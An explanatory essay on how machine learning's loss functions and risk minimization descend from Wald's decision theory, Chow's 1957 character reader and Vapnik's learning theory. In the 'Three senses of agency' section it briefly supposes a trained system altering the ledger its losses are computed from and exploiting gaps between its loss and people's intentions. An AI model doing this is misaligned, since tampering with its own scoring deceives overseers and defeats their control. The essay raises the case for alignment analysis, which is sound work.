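# Loss functions and risk minimization as machine learning's inheritance from decision theory

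## Loss, risk and Bayes rules in Wald's theory, and what they were meant to justify

A loss function assigns a number to each combination of what someone did or predicted and what was actually true, with lower numbers being better. Machine learning, in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written instructions, uses loss functions almost everywhere. Engineers choose a loss, run a program on many examples, and adjust the program until its average loss is low. Spam filters and the language models behind chatbots are both made this way.

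Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked in Vienna and then in New York, developed the vocabulary of loss, risk and Bayes rules between 1939 and 1950, before machine learning programs used it. He built it for a theory of how to act on incomplete data. His theory belongs to decision theory, the study of how someone who does not know all the facts ought to choose. Decision theory centres on the rational agent, who weighs possible outcomes by how likely and how bad they are and chooses accordingly. Training a network also makes a loss small, which may suggest that the trained network is itself a rational agent with the loss as its aim. Whether it is one matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, because people who expect an agent will expect different behaviour and different dangers from people who expect a complicated set of automatic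 responses.

### Wald's problem

Wald trained as a geometer and turned to economics and statistics when the University of Vienna had no post for him. He reached the United States as a refugee in 1938 and soon joined Columbia University. Statisticians then had separate theories for testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, but Wald treated both as choices among actions whose consequences depend on something unknown. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds all the main concepts of the later theory in a 1939 article, though not always under their later names. During the war Wald worked on quality inspection for the military, which involved deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of items, such as ammunition, after testing a few of them. In 1945 he connected his theory with game theory, and he later brought this work together in a book, *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950).

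Acceptance of a lot is also the book's first example, and a simplified version is enough to define every term. A factory receives a batch of parts. A good batch has 10% defective parts and a bad one 40%, but the two look the same from outside. The inspector must accept or reject the whole batch. Accepting a bad batch costs 10 (thousand dollars, say), rejecting a good one costs 4, and the two correct decisions cost nothing. Testing every part would be too expensive, so the inspector tests one. Wald added the cost of gathering data to the losses, but here that cost is the same under every rule, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

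The *state*, good or bad, is the fact the inspector does not know. The *actions* are accept and reject. The *loss* is the table of costs, whose entries are 10, 4 and two zeros. A *decision rule* assigns an action to each possible test result, so with two results and two actions there are four rules.

The *risk* of a rule, in Wald's sense, is its average loss over the data it might see, for one fixed state. Nikulin, in *Decision function*, writes it as

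$$R(\theta,\delta) = \mathbf{E}_\theta[L(\theta,\delta(X))],$$

where $\theta$ is the state, $\delta$ the rule, $X$ the data, $L$ the loss, and $\mathbf{E}_\theta$ the average over data when $\theta$ is the true state. Take the rule "accept if the item is sound". A good batch yields a defective item one time in ten; the inspector then wrongly rejects and loses 4, so the risk is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. A bad batch yields a sound item six times in ten, and the risk is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

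| Rule | Risk if good | Risk if bad | Average if 70% of batches are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 10 | 3.00 |
| Accept if the item is sound | 0.4 | 6 | 2.08 |
| Always reject | 4 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Accept if the item is defective | 3.6 | 4 | 3.72 |

### Comparing rules

Each rule has two risks, so the rules cannot yet be ranked in a single order. Wald began with the comparison that needs the fewest assumptions. One rule is *uniformly better* than another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no rule is uniformly better than it. In his example, an experimenter takes nine measurements from a bell curve with known spread and unknown centre, and must decide whether the centre lies below zero. Deciding by the average is uniformly better than deciding by the median, because its risk is the same where neither decision counts as wrong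 and lower everywhere else.

In the batch example, the rule "accept if the item is defective" takes the evidence the wrong way round, yet none of the other three rules is uniformly better. Always rejecting has a higher risk on good batches (4 against 3.6), and the remaining two have higher risks on bad ones. But the inspector can do better on both by tossing a fair coin before the test and following "accept if sound" on heads and "always reject" on tails. This mixture's risks are halfway between those of its two parts, which gives 2.2 on good batches and 3 on bad ones, compared with 3.6 and 4 for "accept if defective". That rule is therefore inadmissible once the inspector may randomize, which Wald's theory allows throughout.

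The other three rules are all admissible, so the inspector needs another way to choose among them. One possibility is a *prior*, a probability for each state before the data come in. If 70% of batches are good, "accept if sound" has an average risk of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.08, the lowest in the table. A rule with the lowest average risk under a prior is a *Bayes rule* for that prior. This is different from Bayes' theorem, which is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. But Wald proved that one can find a Bayes rule by using the theorem to revise the prior after each possible observation and then taking the action with the lowest expected loss. A sound item raises the probability of "good" from 0.7 to about 0.78. Accepting now has an expected loss of 2.22 and rejecting one of 3.11, so the inspector accepts. A defective item lowers the probability to about 0.37, and rejecting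 then has a much lower expected loss than accepting. The preferred rule changes with the prior. If the prior probability of "good" is below 0.625, the inspector should reject without looking at an item, and if it is above about 0.91, accept without looking.

The other criterion is worst-case risk, which a *minimax rule* minimizes. Among the four unrandomized rules, the lowest worst-case risk is 4. An inspector who follows "accept if sound" with probability 5/12 and "always reject" with probability 7/12 has a risk of 2.5 in both states. No rule has a lower worst-case risk, because the lowest average risk under a prior of 0.625 on "good" is 2.5, and a rule with both risks below 2.5 would have an average below 2.5. That prior is *least favourable*, meaning that the lowest attainable average risk is highest under it. Wald proved that in problems with finitely many states and actions, some minimax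 rule is always a Bayes rule for a least favourable prior.

### The complete class theorem

Priors enter Wald's theory mainly through one result. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, the plan for gathering data is fixed, and the chooser may randomize. Then for every rule that is not a Bayes rule for any prior, some Bayes rule is uniformly better. Wald called a class of rules with this property *complete*, hence the name complete class theorem. Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* gives an early and slightly weaker version, which says that under mild conditions, for any rule outside the class of Bayes rules, some Bayes rule has a risk at least as low in every state.

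A graph of the batch example shows why the theorem holds. Each rule is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its risk if the batch is good and whose vertical coordinate is its risk if the batch is bad. If the inspector chooses between two rules by tossing a weighted coin, the resulting rule lies on the straight line joining their points. The four original rules and all their mixtures therefore fill a four-sided figure with the original rules at its corners. Lower and further left is better, and a rule is admissible when the region below and to the left of its point contains no other point of the figure.

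Now take any admissible point. The figure is convex, meaning that the line between any two of its points stays inside it, and so is the region of would-be improvements. The two do not overlap. A standard result in geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem, then guarantees a straight line that runs between them. Write it as

$$a\,r_{\text{good}} + b\,r_{\text{bad}} = c.$$

The region of improvements extends without limit to the left and downward, so a line that stays out of it cannot have a negative coefficient once the signs are chosen so that the figure lies on the high side. Dividing the coefficients $a$ and $b$ by their sum gives two non-negative numbers that add up to one, which form a prior. Every point of the figure lies on or above the line, so the admissible rule has the lowest average risk under that prior and is therefore a Bayes rule. For the minimax mixture, the line runs along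 the figure's lower edge, 0.625 $r_{\text{good}}$ + 0.375 $r_{\text{bad}}$ = 2.5, so the least favourable prior puts probability 0.625 on good and 0.375 on bad.

A rule that is not Bayes is therefore inadmissible. Because the figure includes its boundary, some admissible rule improves on any inadmissible one, and that admissible rule is Bayes. *Complete Class*, an online essay on the foundations of decision theory, presents the proof in this geometric form.

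Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability. Otherwise, it may have unnecessarily high risk in a state that the prior rules out. Suppose good batches contained no defective parts and the inspector was certain the batch was good. "Always accept" and "accept if sound" would both have an average risk of zero, so both would be Bayes rules, but the second would have lower risk if the batch were bad. Wald noted that some Bayes solutions are inadmissible and that the exact conditions for admissibility had not yet been studied thoroughly.

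For problems with infinitely many states, Wald widened the class to include rules whose average risk comes arbitrarily close to the minimum along a sequence of priors, and he compared them only with rules of bounded risk. He recovered the simpler theorem by assuming that the set of states is compact (roughly, that a sequence of states cannot drift out of it) and that the loss varies smoothly with the state.

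No one has to believe the prior in this argument. It comes from the geometry, as the slope of a line, and an onlooker can calculate it for an inspector who has never thought about probabilities. But the onlooker cannot separate the prior from the loss, because the ranking of the rules at a prior of 0.7 depends only on the products 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and 0.3 × 10 = 3. An inspector who thought the two kinds of batch equally likely, and who faced losses of 5.6 and 6, would rank every rule the same way. The weights also need not be probabilities. As *Complete Class* points out, if the axes stand for two people instead of two states, the same proof yields the weight that each person's interests carry in a compromise between them.

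### What Wald claimed for it

Wald's claims about how people ought to choose were modest. His firmest recommendation was to judge a rule by its risks, and he introduced even that with the words "it seems reasonable". He treated the loss as "a datum of the problem", though he knew it was sometimes hard to specify, especially when the action was to accept or reject a scientific hypothesis. For such cases he suggested assigning a loss of 1 to every wrong decision and 0 to every correct one. He also considered errors that are hard to measure on a common scale, as when one leads to deaths and the other loses money. A statistician may then prefer to limit the probability of the more serious error, and Wald allowed for this by restricting the rules from which the experimenter chooses.

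Wald wrote that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. He discussed Bayes solutions mainly because they enter into the theorems. He thought minimax was a reasonable criterion when no prior is available, and he supported it with an analogy to a two-player game in which Nature picks the state and the experimenter picks the rule. He acknowledged that the analogy fails in one respect, since Nature can hardly be supposed to want the experimenter to lose, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

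Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, reads the theory in a similar way. Almost everyone accepts that a chooser should avoid a dominated action. An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Manski argues that there is no clearly best way to choose among the undominated actions, and that averaging under a prior and guarding against the worst case are two proposals among several. As far as he knows, Wald did not address how a planner might arrive at a measure of welfare. Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian economist, later proposed that econometricians interview politicians about hypothetical choices.

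Manski also points out that a decision rule in Wald's sense, which is any mapping from data to actions, need not involve inferring the state. Wald's criteria apply equally whether or not a rule does.

Some later writers have gone further and used the complete class theorem to justify Bayesian decision theory. *Complete Class* defends it as a better foundation than the more familiar Dutch book and money pump arguments. In a Dutch book argument, a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In a money pump, a person who prefers strawberry to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry pays a little for each swap and keeps swapping forever. Both arguments depend on an imagined exploiter, which *Complete Class* considers a weak reason to change a decision when no exploiter is present. The theorem instead offers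 the person an improvement in the decision they actually face.

That is a real advantage, but the argument assumes that we already have the probability of each observation in each state, a numerical loss, and coins with known odds. *Complete Class* acknowledges these assumptions and sketches repairs, such as treating a measurement error as part of the state. It also restricts itself to finite problems and concedes that the case for Bayesianism is weaker outside them. Even if all the repairs succeed, an inspector who puts 0.99 on "good" despite long experience to the contrary, and accepts everything, still uses an admissible rule. The theorem rules out only risk that the inspector could have avoided whatever the state. It doesn't settle which prior is sensible or whether the loss is the right one.

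### What the axioms of utility added

The stronger picture of a rational agent came from elsewhere. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who had once been Wald's employer in Vienna, published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added a proof about utility to its second edition in 1947. They began with a person's preferences among lotteries, that is, among options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and required four things of them:

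- The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C (transitivity).
- If B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with a given chance of A, and otherwise C, to one with the same chance of B, and otherwise C (independence).

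Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as though they assigned each outcome a number, its *utility*, and picked the lottery with the highest expected utility. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

Leonard Savage, a statistician, went further in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by not assuming known probabilities. His chooser has preferences among acts, each of which leads to some consequence in each state of the world. He derived from a longer list of axioms both a utility for consequences and a subjective probability for states, such that the chooser prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires the chooser to compare two acts without regard to the states in which they have the same consequence. To obtain a unique probability, Savage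 also had to assume that a consequence has the same value in every state. Without that assumption, a change in the chooser's probabilities can be offset by a change in the values, as with the inspector's prior and costs.

Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so someone who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has reason to compare gambles by their average loss, provided that the losses are measured on that person's utility scale. Wald had not supplied this justification for his averages. He set the loss of a correct decision at zero in every state, so his loss measures the shortfall from the best available action and leaves out how bad the state itself is. Suppose that a bad batch also costs the factory 5 in delays, whatever the inspector does. Including the 5 in the loss raises every rule's average by the same amount, so the Bayes choice doesn't change. The minimax rule, however,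 becomes "always reject", because any chance of accepting now pushes the worst case above 5. Manski accordingly treats maximizing the lowest welfare and minimizing the greatest regret (the shortfall) as separate criteria.

The axioms are binding only on someone who already regards them as demands of reason, and many people do not. In 1953 Maurice Allais described pairs of choices that many careful people make and that violate the independence axiom, and in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg did the same for the sure-thing principle. Some theorists call these choices mistakes, while others have changed the axioms to allow them.

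Between them, Wald and the axiomatists left four claims attached to the practice of minimizing expected loss:

1. The loss measures consequences for someone. In the example it is the factory's money.
2. The chooser compares all the available rules, and so does not settle for the best of a convenient few.
3. The chooser handles uncertainty about the state through a prior or through the worst case.
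4. A rational chooser ought to comply, and someone who does otherwise is making an error.

None of the four is part of the arithmetic, so an engineer can write down a loss and reduce it while rejecting them all.

### What a trained network is

In the late 1950s, pattern recognition researchers who wanted machines to read printed letters borrowed the loss function from statistical decision theory and used it to express "learning" mathematically (Mendon-Plasek, 2020, *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*). Most of their successors train *neural networks*, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. (Wald called the loss a "weight function", but that use of the word is unrelated.) An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to each sum, and repeats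 this through many layers. The output is another list of numbers, such as a probability for each possible label.

*Gradient descent* is the usual way to set the weights. The training program takes some examples and computes the network's average loss on them. It also computes the gradient, which records how fast that average would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

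$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $\nabla L(w)$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the size of the step. A large network may go through this cycle hundreds of thousands of times. The procedure is local. It improves the function that the network currently computes and never surveys all the functions that the network could compute, so the second claim on the list is already in doubt.

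The examples come from a *training distribution*, meaning whatever source determines which cases turn up and how often. Learning theorists use "risk" in a second sense, to mean the average loss of one fixed predictor over new examples from an unknown distribution. Wald's risk for "accept if sound" is a pair of numbers, 0.4 and 6, one for each state. If the rule is used at a factory where 70% of the batches are good, its risk in the learning theorist's sense is the single number 2.08. The frequency of good batches at that factory takes the place of the prior, so no one has to form an opinion about how likely a good batch is. But the number holds only for that factory, and it stops being a reliable guide if the supplier changes and most batches are bad.

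Many systems act as well as predict. A *policy* is a rule, here usually a trained network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. "Accept if the item is sound" is a policy, and so are Wald's decision rules. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error, the system tries actions and a scoring procedure assigns each a number, the *reward*. The training program then uses the rewards to change the network's weights so that highly scored actions become more likely in similar circumstances. Reward resembles a loss with the sign reversed. Like a loss, it comes from outside the network, which may never receive it as an input.

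### Three senses of agency

Suppose engineers train a small network on records of past batches, with the factory's costs as the loss, to accept or reject batches at the factory gate. Suppose also that the network learns to accept a batch exactly when the tested item is sound. Someone who calls this network a decision-theoretic agent could mean any of three things.

In the *as-if sense*, the machine's behaviour can be described as minimizing expected loss for some prior and some loss. The gate machine qualifies, with the factory's costs and any prior on "good" between 0.625 and about 0.91. A wire from the testing device to the gate would also qualify. Because the as-if sense is so easy to satisfy (some writers suspect that any behaviour satisfies it for a suitably chosen utility), little follows from it. We can conclude that no other rule is uniformly better for batches of this kind at these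 costs, but we can't use the description to predict what the machine will do when circumstances change.

In the *mechanism sense*, a system is an agent if it internally represents outcomes, weighs them by probability and value, and chooses accordingly. Suppose that a shortage raises the loss from rejecting a good batch from 4 to 40, and that the machine receives this information. With 70% of batches good, always accepting still has an average loss of 3, while "accept if sound" now averages 4.6. A machine that weighs outcomes, and counts the factory's losses among the things it values, will start to accept everything. The wire was indistinguishable from such a machine on the original records, but it will keep rejecting batches with a defective item.

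In the *same-objective sense*, the system pursues the loss or reward on which it was trained, including in new situations. This is a claim about what the system aims at, and a system can be an agent in the mechanism sense without meeting it. If all the good batches in the records came in blue crates, a machine that reasons carefully about how to let in blue crates would have had the same low loss in training as one that pursues low loss itself. The difference would show only when a bad batch arrived in blue. A machine that does pursue the loss itself would have a reason to alter the ledger from which the factory calculates the losses, if it had access to it.

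Each sense therefore leads to different predictions about situations that training did not cover, which are the ones alignment researchers care about most. If a system is only an as-if agent, they should expect it to keep behaving as it did in training, even where that behavior no longer fits. An agent by mechanism will adapt and may find means to its ends that nobody foresaw, so researchers need to know what those ends are. They can infer the ends from the training loss only if the system is an agent in the same-objective sense, and then it has a reason to exploit every gap between that loss and what people actually wanted.

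## A character reader with the cost of each error written in, 1957

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the American office-machine maker Burroughs Corporation, designed a character reader around Wald's theory. It was meant to read numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A read head turns each passing character into an electrical signal, and the machine samples the signal's voltage at several points. If the print were perfect and the parts noiseless, every four would produce the same list of voltages, and the machine would only have to match it. Worn type and electrical noise alter the voltages, so a four can look like a nine. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) therefore lets the machine reject a doubtful character, which someone can then check by hand. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala,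 1977) reprints the paper with a sequel that Chow published in 1970.

In Wald's terms, the state is the character on the paper, the data are the voltages, and the actions are the possible readings plus rejection. Chow gave every pair of character and action a weight, and like Wald he took the weights as given in advance. He wrote that the loss "should be regarded as negative utility" and might be in dollars. He required an error to have a greater weight than a rejection, and a rejection a greater weight than a correct reading. He thought errors would usually weigh far more than rejections, because an error goes undetected.

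Separate weights also let the designer treat some errors as worse than others. Chow pointed out that registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine. He did not say why, but the reason may be that an asterisk in the middle of a sum of money looks wrong, whereas a nine looks like any other digit and changes the amount. So the machine that makes the fewest errors may not be the one that costs its owner least.

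### The optimal reading

Chow assumed that the designer knows how often each character occurs and how probable any set of voltages is for each character. Bayes' theorem then gives every character a *posterior probability*, its probability once the machine has measured the voltages. Write $q_i$ for the posterior probability of character $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for the loss from taking action $j$ when the character is $i$, where action 0 is rejection. The expected loss of action $j$ is

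$$\sum_i w_{ij}\,q_i,$$

and the optimal rule takes whichever action makes this sum smallest. This is Wald's Bayes rule with rejection as one more action. Minimizing the expected loss for each set of voltages separately is enough, because the decision on one set doesn't affect the loss on any other.

The rule becomes simpler if all errors cost the same amount $w_e$, all rejections $w_r$ and all correct readings $w_c$. The best reading is then the most probable character. If its posterior probability is $q$, reading it has an expected loss of $w_e(1-q) + w_c\,q$. Rejecting is cheaper when this exceeds $w_r$, which happens when

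$$q < \frac{w_e - w_r}{w_e - w_c}.$$

If an error has a loss of 10, a rejection 1 and a correct reading 0, the machine should reject any character whose highest posterior probability is below the threshold of 0.9. A smudged character might have a posterior of 0.85 for four, 0.10 for asterisk and 0.05 for nine. Reading it as a four has an expected loss of 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, while rejecting it has a loss of 1, so the machine rejects it even though four is by far the most probable character.

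With unequal costs, the decision also depends on which other characters the mark might be. Suppose that confusing a numeral with an asterisk, in either direction, costs only 2, and that confusing two numerals still costs 10. Reading the same smudge as a four now has an expected loss of 2 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.7, so the machine should accept that reading. If the probabilities of asterisk and nine were swapped, the expected loss would be 1.1 and the machine should reject it.

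| Action | All errors cost 10 (asterisk 0.10, nine 0.05) | Asterisk errors cost 2 (asterisk 0.10, nine 0.05) | Asterisk errors cost 2 (asterisk 0.05, nine 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read as four | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Read as asterisk | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Read as nine | 9.5 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Reject | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Four has a probability of 0.85 in every column, so no single threshold on the top posterior can reproduce the general rule.

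### Errors traded for rejections

Chow also let designers fix the share of characters that the machine may reject and minimize the share it misreads, without specifying costs. The best rule still rejects a character when its highest posterior probability is below a threshold, but the designer now sets the threshold to produce the permitted share of rejections. An office with enough clerks to check 2% of its characters could find its threshold from that figure. If the threshold came out at 0.9, the office would be acting as though an error cost ten times as much as a rejection.

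The 1970 sequel, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, develops this connection. Chow there works with $t$, which is one minus the threshold, and calls it the normalized cost of a rejection. With costs of 10, 1 and 0 it is 0.1. He proves that if $E$ is the share of characters misread and $R$ the share rejected, then, where the curve is smooth,

$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -t.$$

At $t$ = 0.1, a slightly stricter machine avoids about one error for every ten additional rejections. Ten rejections cost 10, the same as one error, so there is nothing to gain from making the machine stricter.

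One of Chow's examples has two equally common characters and a single measurement. The measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the first character and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the second, so the character is ambiguous only when the measurement falls between 0.5 and 1. Three eighths of all characters fall in that range, and two thirds of those are of the first kind. If the machine reads all the ambiguous characters as the first kind, it misreads 12.5% of all characters. If it rejects them instead, it misreads none but rejects 37.5%. Avoiding one error therefore takes three rejections, so rejecting is worthwhile only if the loss from a rejection is less than a third of the loss from an error.

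Chow's formula also gives the error rate from the rejections alone, by adding up the trade-off over all values of $t$ from zero to the one in use. He wanted this because finding the errors in a large sample usually takes slow and expensive human inspection, while the machine can count its own rejections. The calculation is only as accurate as the posteriors that go into it, so Chow suggested comparing the theoretical curve with an observed one to check the designer's assumptions about the characters.

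### How the table of costs shrank

A full table for ten numerals has 110 entries, of which 90 are for errors, ten for rejections and ten for correct readings. Equal costs reduce these to three numbers, and the optimal rule depends only on one ratio formed from them. If the machine must also read every character and a correct reading costs nothing, the expected loss is

$$\sum_{i \neq j} c\,P(\text{character } i \text{ read as } j) = c\,P(\text{error}),$$

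where $c$ is the cost of an error. The same rule is then best whatever $c$ is. An owner who loses a dollar by each error and one who loses a thousand should use the same rule, and the designer need only count mistakes.

Chow had already described the equal-cost case in 1957, and Wald had suggested a loss of 1 for every wrong decision where the real losses were hard to specify. In the following years this special case gradually replaced the general one. W. H. Highleyman's 1961 thesis still uses the term "expected system loss" and makes rejection optional. It applies the theory to recognizing hand-printed numbers and finding where radio signals come from. *Linear Decision Functions, with Application to Pattern Recognition* (Highleyman, 1962) keeps a separate cost for every pair of character and reading and credits Chow with the general solution. It also shows that if every error costs $c$,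 every rejection costs $c_0$ and a correct reading costs nothing, the expected loss is $c$ times the error rate plus $c_0$ times the rejection rate.

Highleyman also limited the choice of rules to linear decision functions, which multiply each measurement by a number and add up the results, so that the boundary between two characters is a straight line or a flat surface. He looked for the linear function closest to the optimal rule, which in general is not linear. A 1966 follow-up, *The estimation of the optimum linear decision function*, replaced his procedure with a step-by-step random search for the linear function with the lowest estimated loss, and obtained better results on the same problem.

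N. D. Tucker, a physics student at St Andrews, complained about the neglect of costs in his doctoral thesis. Tucker (1974), in *A Study of Character Recognition Using Geometric Moments*, found that researchers mentioned loss functions often but generally assumed "simple" ones, with all errors equally costly, and could then ignore them. He blamed this on two things: loss functions are hard to analyse, and they depend on the particular problem. (He also credited Highleyman with showing that Chow's threshold rule minimizes expected loss when costs are constant, although Chow's own paper contains that result.)

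Tucker estimated that one error in character recognition might cost up to a hundred times as much as another. In an example with two measurements and two classes, he calculated that such ratios could move the boundary between the classes over a range of about half the distance between their centres. But he thought that assuming equal costs did little harm in his own data. The measurements usually counted so heavily for or against a character that a small correction made no difference, except very close to the boundary. He used simple losses in his computer trials on hand-drawn capitals and scanned type, and discussed the structure of the cost table in his last chapter.

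By 1971 some researchers equated learning with minimizing a loss. In a conference paper, *A "Crisis" in the Theory of Pattern Recognition*, the Russian scientist Alexander Lerner wrote that learning was no longer "a mysterious phenomenon inherent to living beings". According to Mendon-Plasek, Lerner held that learning was now a matter of minimizing the loss function, and that the remaining role of "computer intuition" was to select the best rule from those that minimize the empirical risk. Empirical risk, the average loss on the available examples, is the central quantity in Vladimir Vapnik's theory of learning. This use of "loss" doesn't require knowing the consequences of a mistake or who bears them.

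### Why engineers took up the loss function

Mendon-Plasek gives two reasons why the loss function became popular in pattern recognition. The first is that engineers needed a way to compare their machines. John Munson of the Stanford Research Institute, for example, worked on a system for reading hand-printed computer code and tested it on alphabets by four people whose writing had not been used to train it. The system classified 80% of the characters correctly, but Munson knew that this figure depended on how he had collected, scanned and processed the writing, which made it hard to compare with other results. The second reason is that people who worked on fingerprints, speech and printed letters wanted a discipline with its own conferences, jobs and funding, and decision theory gave them a common way to state their problems. Chow's version suited this purpose because it left open which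 features of a character to measure and how a machine might learn them.

However, many machine builders ignored the theory until the early 1970s. Laveen Kanal, who surveyed the field in 1968, wrote that theory and practice had developed largely separately. Builders questioned the need for theory, and Kanal thought theorists had made this worse by writing in theorems and proofs. Jacob Rabinow, who built reading machines, said that nobody had ever asked his firm for one that taught itself new characters. Business documents used only a few typefaces, and commercial machines could compare each character with a stored template. In the preface to his 1977 collection, Agrawala recalled that early work on character reading had relied only on ad hoc techniques.

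There is a duller explanation for the disappearance of the costs, which is that they were hard to obtain. Only the bank could say what a misread nine does to its business, and it might never have worked this out. Chow explained what to do with the weights but not how to find them. An engineer with a stack of labelled characters, on the other hand, can count errors without knowing anything about banking. Even in 1992, Geist and Wilkinson, in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, assessed systems by the two rates in Chow's sequel. A buyer can combine such rates with a single price ratio, but cannot recover from them which characters the machine confused. (Unequal costs later returned to machine learning under the name of cost-sensitive learning.)

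Engineers filled in the table with equal numbers because they rarely knew the real costs. That only partly explains why builders ignored the theory, because the probabilities were also hard to obtain. Marill and Green (1960), in *Statistical Recognition Functions and the Design of Pattern Recognizers*, derived the optimal way to assign measurements to categories but found that in practice it would take a prohibitively large sample. Chow admitted that it was not easy to estimate the noise realistically. Even a builder who knew all 110 costs would have been unable to construct the optimal machine, and might reasonably have gone back to templates.

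The scarcity of costs also can't explain why anyone wanted a loss function, since engineers can count errors without decision theory. Mendon-Plasek's account is more convincing here. The wish to compare machines gave engineers another reason to make the costs equal. Suppose one machine misreads ten fours as nines, and another, reading the same documents, misreads twenty fours as asterisks. The first makes fewer errors, but at costs of 10 and 2 per error, its errors cost 100 and the other machine's only 40. A firm with different costs might rank the machines the other way round, so laboratories that wanted one ranking for everybody had to leave out each firm's costs.

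### Whose loss the machine reduces

Chow's full table fits the claim that a loss measures consequences for someone, because its weights record what each mistake costs the firm that owns the machine. When all errors count the same, the loss still partly tracks the firm's interests, since a machine that makes fewer errors will usually cost the firm less. But a change that lowers the error count may also raise the firm's costs, as the choice between those two machines shows.

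On paper, Chow also followed the method in Wald's theory. His proof covers every possible way of assigning actions to voltages, whereas Highleyman settled for the best linear one. Chow's prior is the frequency of each character, which the firm can count in its own documents, so it need not express anyone's opinion. He didn't use axioms of preference to argue that a rational chooser ought to follow the theory, and he conceded that the optimal system would often be too expensive to build, though engineers might still model real circuits on it. His table of losses leaves out the price of the circuit, so a firm that buys a cruder machine to save money isn't making an error.

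These were choices for Chow and the firm to make, and the machine only carries out the resulting rule. One stage of the circuit computes how probable the measured voltages would be for each character. The next multiplies these numbers by fixed factors, each a frequency times a weight, and adds up the products for each action. A comparator selects the action with the smallest sum. This circuit is closer to the mechanism sense of agency than a wire from a testing device to a factory gate, because it contains quantities that correspond to probabilities and costs. But it has no input for changes in those costs. If misreading a nine becomes more expensive, someone at the firm has to notice, and an engineer has to change the factors.

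If all errors cost the same, the circuit doesn't need to include the costs. Chow's simpler design, the one for a fixed share of rejections, contains only the frequencies and a constant such as 0.9, and it reads and rejects exactly the same characters as the design with costs. The circuit would be the same whether the firm chose 0.9 based on the costs of its errors or on how many rejections its clerks could handle.

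## A zip-code reader and the principle of empirical risk minimization

Around 1990, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read the digits of zip codes on mail. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), Vapnik used the results to illustrate a general theory of learning from examples. Chow's designer had to know how often each character occurs and how probable each set of voltages is, whereas Vapnik's has only a collection of images labeled with the right answers.

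Vapnik describes learning with three components. A *generator* produces inputs $x$ independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. For the postal reader this is the stream of mail, and each input is the image of one digit. A *supervisor* returns a response $y$ to each input, again according to a fixed but unknown distribution. Here the supervisor is whoever labelled the images. A *learning machine* can compute any function $f(x,w)$ in a given set, such as all the functions that one network computes under different settings $w$ of its weights. The task is to choose the function that best approximates the supervisor's responses. Vapnik measures success by the *risk*,

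$$R(w)=\int L(y,f(x,w))\,dP(x,y),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $P$ the joint distribution of images and responses. This average runs over every image that the mail might yield. If a wrong digit has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, the risk is the share of future digits that the machine misreads.

Nobody can calculate the risk, because nobody knows $P$. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) puts the average over the $\ell$ training examples in its place,

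$$R_{\text{emp}}(w)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}L(y_i,f(x_i,w)),$$

and chooses the function for which this average is lowest. (An error count changes in jumps, so engineers usually train on a smoother loss and count the errors afterwards.)

### When the training average misleads

ERM can fail badly. Suppose there are 1,000 rules for telling odd digits from even ones, and each rule assigns "odd" or "even" to every possible image by a coin toss. Any one rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labeling all of ten training images correctly. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 rules does so is about 62%. In that case, ERM would choose a rule with a training error of zero and a true error of 50%.

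By the ordinary law of large numbers, a single rule's error rate on the training examples approaches its true error rate as the examples accumulate. ERM needs more than this, because it selects a rule after the examples are in and may select one that was merely lucky. The training average has to be close to the risk for every function in the set at once. Vapnik calls this *uniform convergence*:

$$\Pr\left\{\sup_{w}\,|R(w)-R_{\text{emp}}(w)|>\varepsilon\right\}\to 0 \quad\text{as } \ell\to\infty,$$

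for any gap $\varepsilon$, however small. He states that ERM approaches the lowest risk in the set if and only if this condition holds. Later Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, refined the condition: only gaps in one direction matter, where a function looks better in training than it is.

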